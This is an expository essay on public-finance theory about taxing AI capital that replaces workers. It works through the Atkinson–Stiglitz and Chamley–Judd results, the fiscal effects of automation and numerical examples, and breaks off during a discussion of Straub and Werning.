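# Should states tax AI capital when it substitutes for labor?

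## What taxing AI capital means and why the question arises

A tax on capital is a tax on income from ownership, such as interest, dividends and profits, or on the value of the assets themselves. Nearly every government levies one, and economists have disagreed for half a century about whether governments should. The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem of 1976 and the Chamley–Judd result of the mid-1980s dominate the argument. Each implies, under conditions that critics dispute, that the best tax on the ordinary return to saving is zero. *Optimal Taxation in Theory and Practice* (Mankiw, Weinzierl and Yagan, 2009) treats the zero rate as the field's benchmark and observes that rich countries tax capital income at rates well above it.

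Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do work that firms used to pay employees for. When a firm replaces an employee with an AI agent, income that went to the worker goes to the owners of chips, data centers and models. Governments in rich countries raise much of their money from wages, so this shift costs them revenue, and it also makes incomes less equal if few people own this capital. Both are reasons to reconsider taxing capital, though a government could also reach the same income by taxing spending, or by taxing only the exceptional profits of AI companies.

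### Capital that does an employee's job

Economists use "capital" to mean produced assets that help to produce something else, such as a lathe, an office block or a program. AI capital is the capital that lets AI do work, including chips, data centers, software, robots and model weights. Model weights are the numbers that a developer sets by training a model and that determine how the model responds.

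Suppose, for illustration, that an insurer pays a claims clerk $60,000 a year, and that an AI agent, a model that carries out jobs of many steps using ordinary software, can process the same claims. The insurer buys no hardware and instead pays a provider for each token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, at a total of $20,000 a year. The contract is for a service, but in economic terms the insurer is renting capital in very small amounts. Part of the $20,000 pays for electricity and the provider's own staff, and part replaces chips as they wear out or become outdated. The rest is the return to whoever financed the chips and the training of the model.

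Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, divide that return into the normal return, which is the risk-adjusted return just large enough to induce the investment, and rent, which is anything above it. (Rent here does not mean the fee for renting the agent.) Suppose investors will finance a data center only if they expect 8 percent a year, because other assets of equal risk pay that much. If the data center earns 20 percent because no rival has a model as good, 8 points are normal return and 12 are rent. A government could take half of the rent and investors would still build, since they would keep 14 percent. If it took half of the whole return, nobody would build a data center that earned exactly 8 percent before tax, because its owners would keep only 4. Much of the dispute over AI taxes depends on how many data centers earn rent and how many earn only the normal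 return.

The clerk's salary belonged to the labor share, the fraction of national income paid to workers; the rest is the capital share. Unless the clerk finds another job at the same pay, labor income falls. The provider gets $20,000 of the salary, and the insurer's owners or customers get the $40,000 that the insurer saves. It is doubtful that this has happened yet on a scale large enough to show up in national accounts. *AI, Automation and Taxation* (Bastani and Waldenström, 2024) plots the labor share in a sample of mostly rich OECD countries from 1995 to 2021, leaving out the income that goes to replacing worn-out capital. The share was between 70 and 90 percent in 1995 and similar in 2021. It fell in the United States and appears to have risen in France, Italy and the United Kingdom. The data end before today's AI agents existed, so they are evidence about computers and industrial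 robots, which did not produce a general decline.

How much the labor share changes when AI gets cheaper depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage change in the ratio of capital to labor that firms use when their relative price changes by one percent. Suppose the price of agents falls by 10 percent relative to clerks' wages. If σ is 0.5, firms use about 5 percent more agents per clerk. This is too small an increase to offset the lower price, so agents' share of total spending on agents and clerks falls. If σ is 2, firms use about 20 percent more agents per clerk, and agents' share rises. Economists call capital and labor gross complements when σ is below one and gross substitutes when it is above one.

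In the limiting case where σ is infinite, an agent and a clerk are interchangeable. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) finds that in this case, if one unit of AI capital does the work of φ workers, its rental price must equal φ times the wage. The gap in the example between $20,000 and $60,000 could not last. Firms would keep replacing clerks until the wage for the job fell or the price of the agent rose enough to close it. After that, each dollar cut from the cost of producing a given output with AI would lower the wage for producing it by a dollar.

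### Four taxes under one name

People who propose to "tax AI" may have any of four taxes in mind, and each treats the insurer's agent differently.

| Tax | What it falls on | In the insurer's case | Does it reach the normal return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital tax | Income from all capital, or its value | The return on the provider's chips, and equally on the insurer's offices | Yes |
| Automation tax ("robot tax") | Machines or software that replace workers, at a higher rate than other capital | The chips and the agent, but not the offices | Yes, for that capital only |
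| Consumption tax on AI services | What households spend on AI | Nothing on the insurer's bill; the clerk's private chatbot subscription bears it | No |
| Rent tax | Returns above the normal return | Only what the provider earns beyond the return its investors required | No |

A proposal's name is a poor guide to its row in this table. A tax per token is a consumption tax if only households pay it, but a tax on a tool of production if the insurer pays it too. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, treat this line between AI that consumers buy and AI that businesses use to produce as the crucial one, and they put levies on robots and computing power on the business side. A European-style value-added tax already draws the line, because it refunds businesses the tax on what they buy.

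### A capital tax is a tax on later consumption

The case against the capital tax starts from the premise that people save to spend later. A tax on the return to saving therefore raises the price of spending later compared with spending now.

Suppose someone has $1 left after paying income tax and saves it at 5 percent a year. After 30 years it has grown to $4.32. If the government takes 30 percent of the return each year, the saver earns 3.5 percent and ends with $2.81. The tax has removed 35 percent of what the dollar could have bought 30 years away, while a dollar spent today pays nothing. Over ten years the saver has $1.41 instead of $1.63, a loss of 13 percent. Over fifty years it is $5.58 instead of $11.47, and the tax has taken just over half. In general the fraction lost after T years, at return r and tax rate t, is

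1 − [(1 + (1 − t)·r) / (1 + r)]^T

which climbs toward one as T grows, however low the rate. Mankiw and colleagues describe a capital tax as "an ever-increasing tax on consumption further in the future".

A consumption tax takes the same share however long the saver waits. If the tax permanently adds 25 percent to all prices, a saver with $1 can buy 80 cents' worth of goods today or $3.46 worth in 30 years. Either way the tax takes a fifth, and the reward for waiting stays at 5 percent a year. The British research institute IFS therefore treats how savings are taxed as the critical difference between an income tax and a consumption tax.

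How much harm the slope does depends on how savers respond, which is an empirical question. The 30 percent tax creates a tax wedge, a gap between the 5 percent that the user of capital pays and the 3.5 percent that the saver receives. If people save the same amount regardless, the wedge does little more than move money from savers to the government. If they save much less, or send their savings abroad, firms have less capital, the return before tax rises, and workers with fewer or older machines may earn less. The elasticity of capital supply measures how strongly the stock of capital responds to its after-tax return. It largely determines the incidence of the tax, meaning who ends up poorer because of it, regardless of who sends the payment.

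### How theorists pose the question

In optimal tax theory, a hypothetical government, or planner, chooses taxes to maximize one stated measure of welfare, usually built from the well-being of every person in the economy. Theorists work out how people would respond to each possible set of taxes and how well off each person would be, then find the set that gives the highest total welfare. In *The Base for Direct Taxation*, Banks and Diamond prefer this method to the older approach of declaring income or spending the fair thing to tax and building a system around it, because there was never agreement on how to define a person's capacity to pay.

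An extra dollar does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so the planner wants to redistribute. But taxes change behavior, and redistribution reduces output. If the planner could see each person's earning ability, it could avoid this loss by charging every able person a fixed sum, which nobody could lower by working less. Real governments see only what people earn, which depends on effort as well as ability. A tax of the same amount for everyone avoids this problem but hits the poor hardest. Mankiw and colleagues give the example of Margaret Thatcher's local "community charge" in Britain, which was deeply unpopular and did not last.

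In 1971 James Mirrlees built a formal model of a government that cannot observe people's ability. The government can choose any earnings tax schedule, with any number of brackets and a transfer of any size to the lowest earners. But if it taxes a surgeon's earnings too heavily, the surgeon can work fewer hours, earn what a clerk earns and pay a clerk's tax. The government must therefore leave able people enough income to make their full effort worthwhile. In this approach, a capital tax is justified only if it achieves something the earnings tax cannot achieve alone. It might do so if surgeons who plan to cut their hours save more beforehand than clerks do, because a tax on savings would then make cutting their hours less attractive.

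The Ramsey approach is older and gives the planner fewer kinds of tax to choose from. Stiglitz recounts in *In Praise of Frank Ramsey's Contribution to the Theory of Taxation* that the economist A. C. Pigou asked Ramsey how a government should raise revenue, given that taxes on goods distort what people buy. In his 1927 paper, Ramsey answered that a planner who has to raise a fixed sum from taxes on goods does best with high rates on goods that people keep buying anyway. Later work in this tradition gives the planner a few flat rates, such as one each on wages, consumption and capital income. Mankiw and colleagues object that this rules out better tax systems by assumption. The Mirrlees approach avoids that problem but is more complex.

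A capital tax that is redundant when the planner can set any earnings tax schedule, as in the Mirrlees approach, may be useful when the planner has only a few flat rates, as in the Ramsey approach. The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem comes from the Mirrlees approach and the Chamley–Judd result from the Ramsey approach, so an objection that refutes one may not refute the other.

### Automation and the tax base

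The question is pressing because governments tax wages and profits differently, so a shift of income from one to the other affects the budget. About three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labor, according to Korinek and Lockwood, and labor is also taxed at a higher rate than capital in the European Union (EU).

Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, calculated what that difference would cost the EU's 27 members as automation advances. They start from an identity for the government's deficit before interest payments, b, with every term a share of value added (roughly, the economy's output):

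b = E − t_L·L − t_K·(1 − L) − t_C·(1 − E) − x

Here E is spending on public services such as schools and hospitals, L is the labor share, and t_L, t_K and t_C are the tax rates on labor income, capital income and private consumption. The last term, x, is all other taxes minus transfers and other spending. In the EU as a whole, the 2023 tax rate was 37.0 percent on labor and 19.6 percent on capital. When one point of value added moves from wages to capital, the government therefore loses 0.370 points of revenue and gains 0.196. The deficit widens by about 0.17 points, unless spending on public services shrinks as a share of the economy.

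To see whether it does, Bastani and colleagues built a model with a private sector and a public-service sector, each of which produces by completing many tasks. Capital can do some of the tasks. In their main scenario, AI raises that share by 5 percentage points in the private sector and 2.5 in public services, and using a machine for a task at first cuts the task's cost by 20 percent. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at the world price.

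Output then grows by 12.3 percent and the deficit rises by 0.87 points of value added. Nearly all of the increase, 0.79 points, comes from the tax base. Wages rise by 2.8 percent while capital income rises by 23 percent, so receipts grow more slowly than the economy. This result assumes that public services keep up with what households want as they get richer. If the government instead holds the quantity of services fixed, the deficit falls by 1.54 points, but private consumption grows by 17 percent while schools and hospitals provide only what they did before. Services can grow by 7.3 percent without widening the deficit, but households would want them to grow by 11.3 percent.

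The size of the effect depends a good deal on two assumptions. If foreigners own all the capital that automation adds, and governments tax only their own residents' capital income, the deficit rises by 2.9 points whether or not services grow. This case is relevant to Europe because many of the leading AI firms are American. If the capital stock cannot grow, wages fall by 9 to 10 percent instead of rising, yet the deficit rises by only 0.47 points when services follow demand. The increase in the deficit also varies by country, from 0.41 points in Luxembourg, where the gap between labor and capital tax rates is about 7 points, to 1.43 points in Slovakia, where the gap is 29 points.

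Bastani and colleagues offer these as scenarios, not forecasts. The main scenario's 5-point shift is about as large as the fall in the labor share of the world's corporations between 1975 and 2012, though AI might bring it about faster. The model also assumes that everyone stays employed, and job losses would cut revenue and raise spending on benefits. But if pensions and other cash benefits rose only with prices or wages, they would shrink as a share of the economy by more than the deficit grows.

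If the labor share fell much further, raising tax rates on labor would not make up the lost revenue for long. In Korinek and Lockwood's model, the most that a labor tax can raise, as a share of output, is (1 − α) / (1 + ε·(1 − α)), where α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when a tax lowers their pay. With ε at 0.5, this maximum falls from half of output when the capital share is one third to 18 percent when it is 80 percent.

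So the revenue will have to come from another source, or spending will have to fall. The fiscal model cannot be used to judge whether capital is the right source, because it assumes that tax rates do not affect the capital stock or output, an assumption that opponents of capital taxes reject.

Those who rely on the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem hold that a government free to set its earnings tax should not tax saving, because the earnings tax can achieve the same redistribution more efficiently. The Chamley–Judd result implies that a permanent capital tax eventually shrinks the capital stock and lowers wages, because savers who look far enough ahead cut back until their after-tax return recovers. Korinek and Lockwood accept that labor taxes will fade and would replace them with taxes on consumption and rents, leaving machines untaxed as long as humans remain the main consumers. Growiec, Prettner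 and Szkróbka (2026) support a tax specifically on automation in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, finding that a government should start to tax AI when cognitive workers begin to consider switching to manual jobs. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo support an automation tax for a different reason, arguing that the US tax system favors equipment over labor so heavily that firms already automate too much. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) favors relying more on capital taxes in general as capital income grows, but concedes that capital moves across borders far more easily than workers do and that governments would often have to cooperate to collect the taxes.

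## The case for taxing earnings and leaving saving alone: the Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem

In *The Design of Tax Structure* (1976), Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz proved that, under certain conditions, a government that sets its earnings tax well gains nothing by taxing some goods more heavily than others. Economists working from Ramsey's paper had concluded that a government that taxes wages should also tax goods at different rates. Saving is a way of buying goods later, so Atkinson and Stiglitz's proof also implies a zero tax on the return to saving.

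The theorem has four conditions. The government can choose any earnings tax schedule it likes. People differ only in earning ability, meaning how much they produce per hour. Everyone has the same tastes for goods, so two people with the same money and working hours would buy the same things. Those tastes do not depend on how many hours a person works, which economists call weak separability. In symbols, a person's well-being is u(v(x₁, …, xₙ), l), where the x's are quantities of goods, l is work, and v ranks baskets of goods independently of l.

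Weak separability is false in detail, since people who work long hours buy more ready meals. Without it, as Kaplow (2004) explains in *On the Undesirability of Commodity Taxation*, a government could gain by taxing goods that go with leisure and subsidizing goods that go with work. Cremer, Pestieau and Rochet (2001), in *Direct versus Indirect Taxation*, acknowledge that empirical work has questioned the condition. They reply that the theorem is roughly right unless hours have a substantial effect on what people will pay for goods, and that nobody had yet shown such an effect. Most of the dispute over saving has therefore concerned the other conditions. (The theorem also takes relative wages as given, which matters for taxes on machines.)

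### Saving as a purchase of later goods

In the theorem, dinner tonight and dinner in thirty years are different goods, and a tax on the return to saving raises the price of only the later one. At 5 percent interest, taxing the return at about 16 percent for 30 years raises that price by a quarter.

A tax on saving distorts two choices, as the law professor Daniel Hemel explains in *Law and the New Dynamic Public Finance* (2026). It leads people to spend earlier than they otherwise would, or at least in a different pattern. It also makes work less rewarding, because one reason to earn money is to spend it later. An earnings tax distorts only the choice about work. A tax on saving therefore needs some advantage over the earnings tax to make up for the extra harm, and the proof shows that it has none under the four conditions.

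### The proof by reform

The original proof compared tax systems that were already the best possible, which made it hard to see why the result holds. Laroque (2005), in *Indirect Taxation is Superfluous under Separability and Taste Homogeneity*, and Kaplow each published a simpler proof. Kaplow's proof starts from any tax system with unequal rates on goods and shows how to reform it so that everybody is better off.

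A clerk has 100 to spend after earnings tax and cares equally about spending now and spending later. Her tastes are logarithmic, so her satisfaction depends on the product of the two amounts, and she always splits her money evenly. All amounts are in today's value, so interest can be ignored. With a 25 percent tax on later goods, the 50 she saves buys only 40, and the government collects 10.

Now the government abolishes the tax on later goods and raises the earnings tax until the clerk is exactly as well off as before. She had 50 now and 40 later, which gave her 50 × 40 = 2,000. Without the tax on later goods, she can reach 2,000 with 44.72 in each period, which costs 89.44. The earnings tax can therefore take 10.56 more from her.

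| | 25% tax on later goods | No such tax, higher earnings tax |
|---|---|---|
| Money after earnings tax | 100 | 89.44 |
| Goods now | 50 | 44.72 |
| Goods later | 40 | 44.72 |
| Revenue from the tax on later goods | 10 | 0 |
| Extra revenue from the earnings tax | 0 | 10.56 |

The government can do the same at every level of earnings. A surgeon with 200 to spend was paying 20 in tax on later goods, and the earnings tax can take 21.11 from her instead. Each level of earnings now buys a basket exactly as satisfying as before, so the level that was best for each woman is still best, and neither changes how much she works. In particular, the surgeon has no new reason to cut her hours and earn a clerk's pay. This step requires weak separability and identical tastes. Without them, no single adjustment at the clerk's level of pay would leave both the clerk and a surgeon earning that pay as well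 off as before.

The extra 0.56 is a real saving of resources, because the clerk's old basket cost 90 to produce and her new one costs 89.44. In general the new basket must be cheaper. If she could still afford the old one at the undistorted prices, she would rearrange it and end up better off, but the reform holds her well-being constant. The government then returns the surplus to everyone in equal amounts. People may work slightly less as a result, but Kaplow shows that some net gain remains, so everyone ends up better off.

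Surgeons pay more than clerks under a tax on saving because they have more money, which the earnings tax already tracks. Once we know what a person earns, we learn nothing more about her ability from what she saves, so a tax on saving is less useful for redistribution than it looks.

Kaplow's version meets the objection that real earnings taxes are badly designed, because his reform works from any starting earnings tax schedule. It also works if the government only reduces the differences between tax rates on goods by the same proportion, rather than eliminating them. But the government must be able to change the earnings tax along with the tax on goods. Atkinson and Stiglitz wrote in a later textbook that the result does not apply where the government cannot do this.

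A small tax on saving does little damage, so even a slight failure of one of the theorem's conditions can justify such a tax. In the example, abolishing a tax on saving that raised 10 frees only 0.56. A tax that doubles the price of later goods raises 25, and abolishing it frees 4.29. At 5 percent interest over 30 years, this tax is equivalent to a 48 percent tax on the return. Quadrupling the tax rate thus raises the loss more than sevenfold.

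### If high earners are more patient

The clerk and the surgeon above save the same share of their income. But if able people are also more patient, a surgeon who cuts her hours to earn a clerk's pay will save more than a real clerk does. Suppose she saves 60 of her 100 and the clerk saves 50. The 25 percent tax on later goods then takes 12 from her and 10 from the clerk, while any earnings tax must take the same amount from both. The government can cut the earnings tax at the clerk's pay level by enough to compensate the clerk and still leave the surgeon with less reason to cut her hours than before, so it can tax surgeons' full earnings more heavily.

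Emmanuel Saez (2002), in *The Desirability of Commodity Taxation under Non-Linear Income Taxation and Heterogeneous Tastes*, turned this into a test. Suppose everyone who earns $100,000 worked less and earned $90,000 instead. If they then saved as much on average as people who already earn $90,000, the theorem holds for saving, provided that, among people with the same income, those who save more respond to taxes in the same way as the rest and the government cares equally about both groups. Saez's example of a good that may break this last assumption is medical care, since people with large medical bills have less left for everything else. If the former $100,000 earners still saved more, a tax on saving is worthwhile. Saez thought this likely, partly because high earners may have had a better financial education.

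Differences in taste do not by themselves invalidate the theorem. Gauthier and Laroque (2009) show that it still holds if the government can observe the differences, as it can with a handicap or family size, and can vary the earnings tax accordingly. *Optimal Redistribution via Income Taxation and Market Design* (2025) extends it to unobservable differences, provided that they are statistically independent of ability, do not change how much an extra dollar is worth to a person, and do not affect how much the government cares about that person. Patience is hard to observe and may well be correlated with ability, so on Saez's account neither extension justifies a zero tax rate on saving.

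The second reply is that the resulting tax may be tiny. In *Capital Taxation in the Middle of History*, Hemel (2024) reports an estimate by Mikhail Golosov and coauthors that differences in taste for saving justify a tax on capital income of 2 percent on average in the United States, and 4.5 percent on high earners. He also reports that Saez and Stefanie Stantcheva, using another model that allows for such differences, arrive at more than 40 percent. Differences in patience may justify some tax on saving, but economists disagree on whether it would be trivial or close to what many countries charge now.

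### If people inherit different amounts

Cremer and colleagues think the theorem's most fundamental flaw is another assumption, that people differ only in earning ability. In their model, people also start with different endowments, which they interpret as inherited wealth and which the government cannot observe. An heir buys more of everything than someone with the same salary who inherited nothing, so a tax on goods that nobody inherits indirectly taxes the inheritance.

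They computed the best tax for an economy of four equally common types: low or high productivity (5 or 10), combined with a small or large endowment (2 or 10). They chose tastes for which equal taxes on all goods would be best if only productivity varied. With unequal endowments, the best tax on the good that nobody inherits was 7 percent. It changed with the size of the gap and with who had the wealth:

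| Endowments (small, large) | Link between wealth and productivity | Best tax |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 6 | none | 0% |
| 4, 8 | none | 2% |
| 2, 10 | none | 7% |
| 0, 12 | none | 14% |
| 2, 10 | the productive hold all the large endowments | 17% |
| 2, 10 | the unproductive hold all the large endowments | −2% (a subsidy) |

If the planner cared only about the poorest type, the tax rose to 76 percent. Cremer and colleagues call the parameters hypothetical, so the ranking of the cases is informative, but not the rates.

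Cremer and colleagues' argument for taxing interest assumes that the tax office cannot see inherited wealth. Their follow-up paper, *Capital income taxation when inherited wealth is not observable* (1999), calls this assumption extreme but defends it on the ground that in many countries heirs fail to report much financial wealth. If the tax office can see an inheritance, the government should tax it directly, which need not discourage anyone from saving. By the model's logic, the government would take all the inherited wealth it can see and use the tax on interest for the rest.

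The follow-up also weakens the case for a positive tax rate on interest. In its model, parents enjoy giving and spend money to make a large bequest more likely. A tax on interest makes that more expensive, so the next generation inherits less and the economy is poorer. The best rate can therefore be negative, though it is more likely to be positive when the children who inherit most are also the most able. The theorem no longer holds once inheritance is included, but whether saving should be taxed or subsidized depends on why parents leave money and who receives it.

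In *Pareto Efficient Taxation and Expenditures* (2017), Stiglitz himself calls the conclusion that capital should not be taxed a misreading of the 1976 result, which required ability to be the only unobservable difference between people. He argues for a presumption in favor of a positive capital tax.

### If nobody knows what they will earn

In the 1976 model, people work for one period, retire, and know from the start what they can earn. Hemel's 2026 article surveys the new dynamic public finance, a literature whose models drop that last assumption. These models give a reason to tax saving even when everyone has the same tastes and nobody inherits anything.

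The reason is that the government wants to insure people against a collapse in their earning ability, but it can see only that they earn less. Someone who can still work can save heavily while earning well, then stop working and live comfortably on the savings and the insurance payments. A tax on saving makes this plan less attractive.

Suppose a woman spends 50 now and has an even chance of still being able to earn later. The government's plan lets her spend 60 later if she can earn and 40 if she cannot. The difference is her reason to keep working if she can. Her utility is again logarithmic, and interest exactly offsets her impatience.

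The government can check whether it is delivering this at the lowest cost by cutting her spending now by 1 percent and raising it later by 1 percent in either case. With logarithmic tastes a 1 percent change is worth the same at any level, so she is as well off as before and has the same reason to work. The cut frees 0.50. The increase costs 0.60 or 0.40, which is 0.50 on average, so there is nothing to gain and the plan is already as cheap as possible. For tastes in general the condition is

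1/u′(c₁) = E[1/u′(c₂)] / (βR)

where c₁ and c₂ are spending now and later, u′ is the value of one more dollar, E is the average over what may happen, β is the weight a person gives to the future and R is what a saved dollar grows to. This is the inverse Euler equation. It contains reciprocals of the value of a dollar, whereas a saver left alone would compare the values themselves, which is the ordinary Euler equation: u′(c₁) = βR·E[u′(c₂)]. Golosov, Narayana Kocherlakota and Aleh Tsyvinski published the foundational paper on the condition in 2003.

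Without a tax, the woman would save more than the plan calls for. A dollar is worth 1/50, or 0.0200, to her today and either 1/60 or 1/40 tomorrow, which averages 0.0208. But each extra dollar saved would weaken her reason to work, because it is worth more to her when she is not working than when she is. A 4 percent tax on her savings removes the gain from saving more, since 96 percent of 0.0208 is 0.0200. In this example the tax rate is the square of the proportional swing in her spending, so a swing of 20 percent up or down gives a rate of 4 percent, and a swing of 50 percent gives 25 percent.

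According to Hemel's 2024 article, Golosov and Tsyvinski put the corresponding tax at 2 percent or less for the risks people actually face. The dynamic models also do not support one flat rate on all savers. They suggest taxing the savings of people who used to earn a lot and now earn little, because that group includes people pretending they can't earn more. Kocherlakota finds that people whose earnings turn out unexpectedly high should get a subsidy on their savings.

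A clerk who loses her job to an AI agent looks the same on her tax return as one who has chosen to stop working, so the tax would fall on her savings too. Hemel answers that people who really have lost their ability to earn will have saved less than those who are pretending, and will gain more from the larger benefits that the tax makes possible. If the government can verify why she lost her job, for instance because her employer closed the whole department, it can support her fully without tempting anyone to pretend, and this reason for taxing saving disappears. AI therefore strengthens the argument only if it makes earnings riskier in ways the government cannot verify.

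### Pay that arrives as profit

The proof assumes that the government can see earnings. The owner of a small firm can often choose between paying herself a salary and leaving the money in the firm as profit, and if the state taxed wages at 37 percent and profits at nothing, she would choose profit. If she runs the business with AI agents and no staff, it is even harder to tell how much of the firm's income is pay for her judgment and how much is a return on its software. This is a good argument against a wide gap between the tax rates on wages and profits, but a weaker one for taxing the interest on a retired clerk's savings, which is clearly not wages.

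Another practical reason to tax capital is that some young people cannot borrow. An earnings tax takes money from them when they have least, while a capital tax falls mostly later in life. However, a government can address this by taxing young people's earnings less, since age is easy to observe and hard to fake.

### Wealth that already exists

Every version of the theorem so far assumes the government sets taxes before anyone has saved. In his 2024 article, Hemel calls this the perspective of the beginning of history and contrasts it with a 1980 paper by Stanley Fischer. In Fischer's model, the planner chooses taxes again after people have saved. Taxing their wealth can no longer discourage them from accumulating it, so a planner who wants to redistribute takes all of it. Real governments are somewhere in between, because large fortunes already exist and people will still decide whether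 to save in the future.

Hemel argues that a zero rate is the best policy only under very particular assumptions about how far people trust the government. If they trust it completely, it should tax existing wealth very heavily once, promise never to do so again, and then tax saving at or near zero. If they do not trust it at all, they already expect it to seize their savings, so it gains nothing by holding back. Setting the rate at zero may also make savers less likely to believe it will last. Emmanuel Farhi and coauthors showed that the temptation to confiscate grows with inequality, so a moderate progressive tax on capital now can make a promise not to confiscate later more believable.

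The usual objection to a "one-time" levy is that savers will then expect another, and James Mirrlees dismissed the idea as "not a serious proposal". Hemel cites postwar Japan as a counterexample. In 1946–47 its government, under Allied occupation, taxed the largest fortunes at 90 percent, and an economic boom followed. But that is one case in exceptional circumstances, and an investor financing a data center next year could reasonably wonder whether it applies. AI hardware wears out or becomes outdated quickly, so its owners must keep reinvesting, and if a levy deterred them, investment would soon fall.

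Hemel's point weakens the case for a zero rate on wealth that people already hold. For new saving, his argument still leads to a rate near zero if trust is complete, but complete trust is doubtful.

### Two clerks with the same salary

Ruth and Tom are claims clerks at an insurer, and each earns $60,000 a year. Ruth owns nothing. Tom owns $500,000 of shares in AI companies, which pay him 8 percent, or $40,000 a year. His total income is $100,000, but he and Ruth owe the same amount under any earnings tax, however many brackets it has. A 20 percent tax on income from shares would take $8,000 from Tom and nothing from Ruth. If the government divided the revenue equally between them, Ruth would be $4,000 better off and Tom $4,000 worse off.

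If the insurer then replaces most of its clerks with AI agents, and pay for the remaining work falls to $20,000, Ruth's income drops to $20,000 and Tom's to $60,000. His income goes from 1.7 times hers to three times hers. The earnings tax now has a smaller base, and Ruth and Tom still owe the same amount.

How Tom got the shares determines which condition fails. If he inherited them, people no longer differ only in earning ability, and Cremer and colleagues' objection applies in full. If he and Ruth earned the same salary and he bought shares while she spent hers, the two have different tastes, but that alone does not justify taxing his return. They had the same opportunities, and the theorem still implies that his savings should go untaxed unless thrift is correlated with ability or the government cares less about thrifty people. If he saved no more than Ruth but picked better shares, returns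 differ between investors, and part of what he earns may be rent.

The theorem can therefore still apply when AI replaces workers, because its conditions do not depend on capital's share of national income. If everyone spent the same proportion of their wages on AI shares, an economy with very high profits could still satisfy those conditions. They fail when earnings do not explain differences in capital ownership, and these unexplained differences account for more of the remaining inequality as wages shrink.

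Even if Tom inherited his fortune, an annual tax on his return is not obviously the right remedy. A one-time tax of 20 percent on his inheritance would raise $100,000. Invested at the same 8 percent, that would earn the government $8,000 a year, the same amount the annual tax collects. But if Ruth starts putting $1,000 a year into the same shares, the annual tax also takes a fifth of her return, which the inheritance tax would leave untouched. The annual tax is better only if the state missed the inheritance when Tom received it or could not value it, or if the fortune arose during his lifetime and never passed through an estate. All of these are more likely for a founder's stake in a private AI company than for shares that a bank holds for a client.

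## The case for a zero capital tax in the long run: the Chamley–Judd result

The Atkinson–Stiglitz theorem takes wages as given, so a tax on saving cannot lower the pay of a worker who owns no capital. The Chamley–Judd result drops that assumption, so a tax that shrinks the capital stock also lowers wages. Over enough years, workers can lose more in wages than the government collects from the owners of capital, which leaves them worse off even if they receive all the revenue. Kenneth Judd and Christophe Chamley concluded, from different models, that the best tax on capital is eventually zero.

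Both models use the Ramsey approach. Many critics disputed their assumptions, but Ludwig Straub and Iván Werning showed that the zero rate does not follow even if those assumptions hold.

### Capitalists who save and workers who do not

Judd (1985), in *Redistributive taxation in a simple perfect foresight model*, divides the population into workers, who spend everything they receive each year, and capitalists, who do no work and live on the return to their capital. Everyone lives forever, which represents families that care about their descendants. The government taxes the return to capital, gives the proceeds to workers and cannot borrow.

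Suppose capitalists are impatient and give next year's well-being a weight, β, of 0.96 relative to this year's. A capitalist will then keep her spending and wealth constant only if each dollar she saves grows to 1/β, or about $1.0417, after tax. If the return is higher, she saves more and gets richer, and if it is lower, she runs down her wealth. In a steady state, where capital, wages and spending are constant, the after-tax return must therefore be about 4.17 percent whatever the tax rate, which means the supply of capital is infinitely elastic in the long run.

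If the government takes half of the net return (the return after replacing worn-out capital), capital must earn 8.33 percent before tax for capitalists to hold it. Capital earns more only when it is scarcer, so they let the stock shrink. The table compares steady states in an economy where capital receives a third of output and 8 percent of the capital stock wears out each year. The last three columns are percentages of the wage without a tax.

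| Tax on the net return | Capital stock | Wage | Transfer paid from the tax | Workers' total income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 88 | 96.0 | 3.8 | 99.8 |
| 50% | 64 | 86.3 | 11.0 | 97.3 |

At a 50 percent tax, workers receive 11 in transfers and lose almost 14 in wages. They would also lose on net with other numbers. In a steady state, workers get what the economy produces, minus the replacement of worn-out capital and the 4.17 percent return that capitalists require. Another machine adds to workers' income as long as it earns more than 4.17 percent before tax. Their income is therefore highest when the return before tax is 4.17 percent, which happens only when the tax is zero. A zero tax is best here even though the calculation gives no weight to the welfare of capitalists.

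Judd's theorem concerns the planner's best plan for all years together, because a comparison of steady states ignores the years it takes to move from one to another. Like the capitalists, the planner weighs next year's well-being at β = 0.96 of this year's. If workers give up one unit of consumption to add a unit of capital, they get R* units next year, where R* is one plus the net return before tax. Once their consumption is constant, the planner gains nothing by adding or removing capital when βR* = 1, so the best plan has R* = 1/β. Capitalists also require R, the after-tax equivalent of R*, to equal 1/β. A capital tax would create a gap between R* and R, so the best long-run tax is zero.

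### One household and a government that needs revenue

Chamley (1986), in *Optimal Taxation of Capital Income in General Equilibrium with Infinite Lives*, asked how a government should pay for its spending. In the version that later work mostly uses, a single household that works and saves represents everyone, so there is nobody to redistribute to. The planner can borrow and can tax wages and the return to capital at flat rates, but it cannot levy a lump-sum tax. In a steady state, as in Judd's model, the household requires a return of 1/β after tax and the planner requires 1/β before tax, so the tax on capital is again zero. The tax on wages raises the revenue.

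Chamley's plan taxes capital heavily in the early years. As in Fischer's model, a planner without limits would confiscate existing capital, because taxing it works like the fixed sum that the planner cannot charge. Chamley therefore capped the tax at 100 percent of the return. He concluded that the best plan is to charge 100 percent for some years and nothing after that, and he warned that the first phase could be long.

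Atkeson, Chari and Kehoe (1999), in *Taxing Capital Income*, extended the zero rate to economies with different kinds of consumers, economies whose growth depends on taxes, and economies open to foreign capital. The result also holds, under stricter conditions, in models where generations succeed one another instead of consumers living forever. The three economists wanted Congress to start dismantling capital taxes immediately, because they thought the legislative delay would serve as the model's opening phase of positive taxes. They were careful to say that they had proved the tax is zero if the economy reaches a steady state, but not that it always reaches one, which later became important.

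### When capitalists save a constant fraction

Straub and Werning (2020), in *Positive Long-Run Capital Taxation*, checked the proofs of both models without changing the models. Judd's theorem assumes that the economy reaches a steady state in which everyone consumes something, and that the planner's shadow prices (how much the planner would gain if each constraint were slightly looser) also converge, but neither has to happen.

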